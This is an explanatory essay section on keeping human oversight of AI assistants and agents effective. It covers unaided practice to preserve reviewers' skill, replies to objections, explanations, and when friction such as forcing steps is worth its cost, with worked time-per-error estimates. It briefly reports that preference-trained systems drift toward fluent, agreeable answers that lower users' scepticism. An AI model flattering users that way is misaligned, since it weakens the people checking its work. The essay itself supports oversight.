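**Unaided practice** means regularly doing the underlying work without AI, so that reviewers keep the knowledge they need to recognise errors. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI. This supports unaided work for learners, but an experienced analyst may need much less of it.

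Practice could save more time than it takes if it prevents a decline in skill. Suppose the analyst checks the most doubtful claims for forty minutes a day and finds an average of 2.4 errors, as with assistant B's flags. If lost skill raised the time per check from two minutes to three and lowered the share of errors found from 80% to 70%, the analyst would find only 1.4 a day, or 20 fewer over 20 working days. If four hours of unaided work a month prevented the whole decline, it would be worthwhile as long as each missed error wasted more than 12 minutes. Researchers would have to follow workers for months to find out whether practice prevents the decline.

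Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users supervise differently from beginners, but nobody has shown that they catch more errors.

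Better tools and explanations can help a great deal if they make checking easier and don't just add more to read. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but argue that users often don't read explanations closely, and that no interface can fix an overlong shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

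The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will make systems that reliable, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. Their reply is a good reason to keep overseeing current systems, but it doesn't show that people will always need to.

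### When friction is worth its cost

Forcing steps use up the attention they are meant to protect. Suppose a 30-second pause before each claim raised the analyst's chance of correcting an error by 19 percentage points, as the forcing designs did in the meal experiment. Pausing on all 200 claims would take 100 minutes and prevent 0.76 errors on average, or about 130 minutes per error prevented. Pausing only on assistant B's twenty doubtful claims would take ten minutes and prevent 0.57 errors on average, or about 18 minutes per error prevented. Both figures assume that the pause never leads the analyst to reject a correct claim.

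The benefit may also fade. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and each of Ghosh and colleagues' sessions about an hour, so neither study shows what happens after weeks of use. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt endless scrolling through short videos, warns that people may respond to a fixed intervention at first but gradually ignore it as the novelty wears off. The same could happen with a question that appears before every AI answer.

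Designers have many alternatives to try, since *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found 73 kinds of friction in just 24 papers on various technologies. Changing the question may keep people from answering by reflex, but they then have to spend attention understanding each new one. Asking less often saves attention whether or not it prevents reflexive answers.

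Forcing steps can also widen the gap between users, because those who dislike effortful thinking may spend the time without thinking any harder. Users need some knowledge of the subject too, since someone who knows nothing about tenancy law can only guess if an interface asks for their answer first.

A forcing step is therefore most useful when a mistake would be serious, there is a specific reason for doubt and the user can resolve it. Before an agent pays a new supplier, for example, the interface could ask the user to type the amount and account number from the invoice, then compare them with the agent's figures. That takes less than a minute and could stop a payment that the user can't get back. Requiring the same step before every spelling correction would waste time and get people used to clicking through it.
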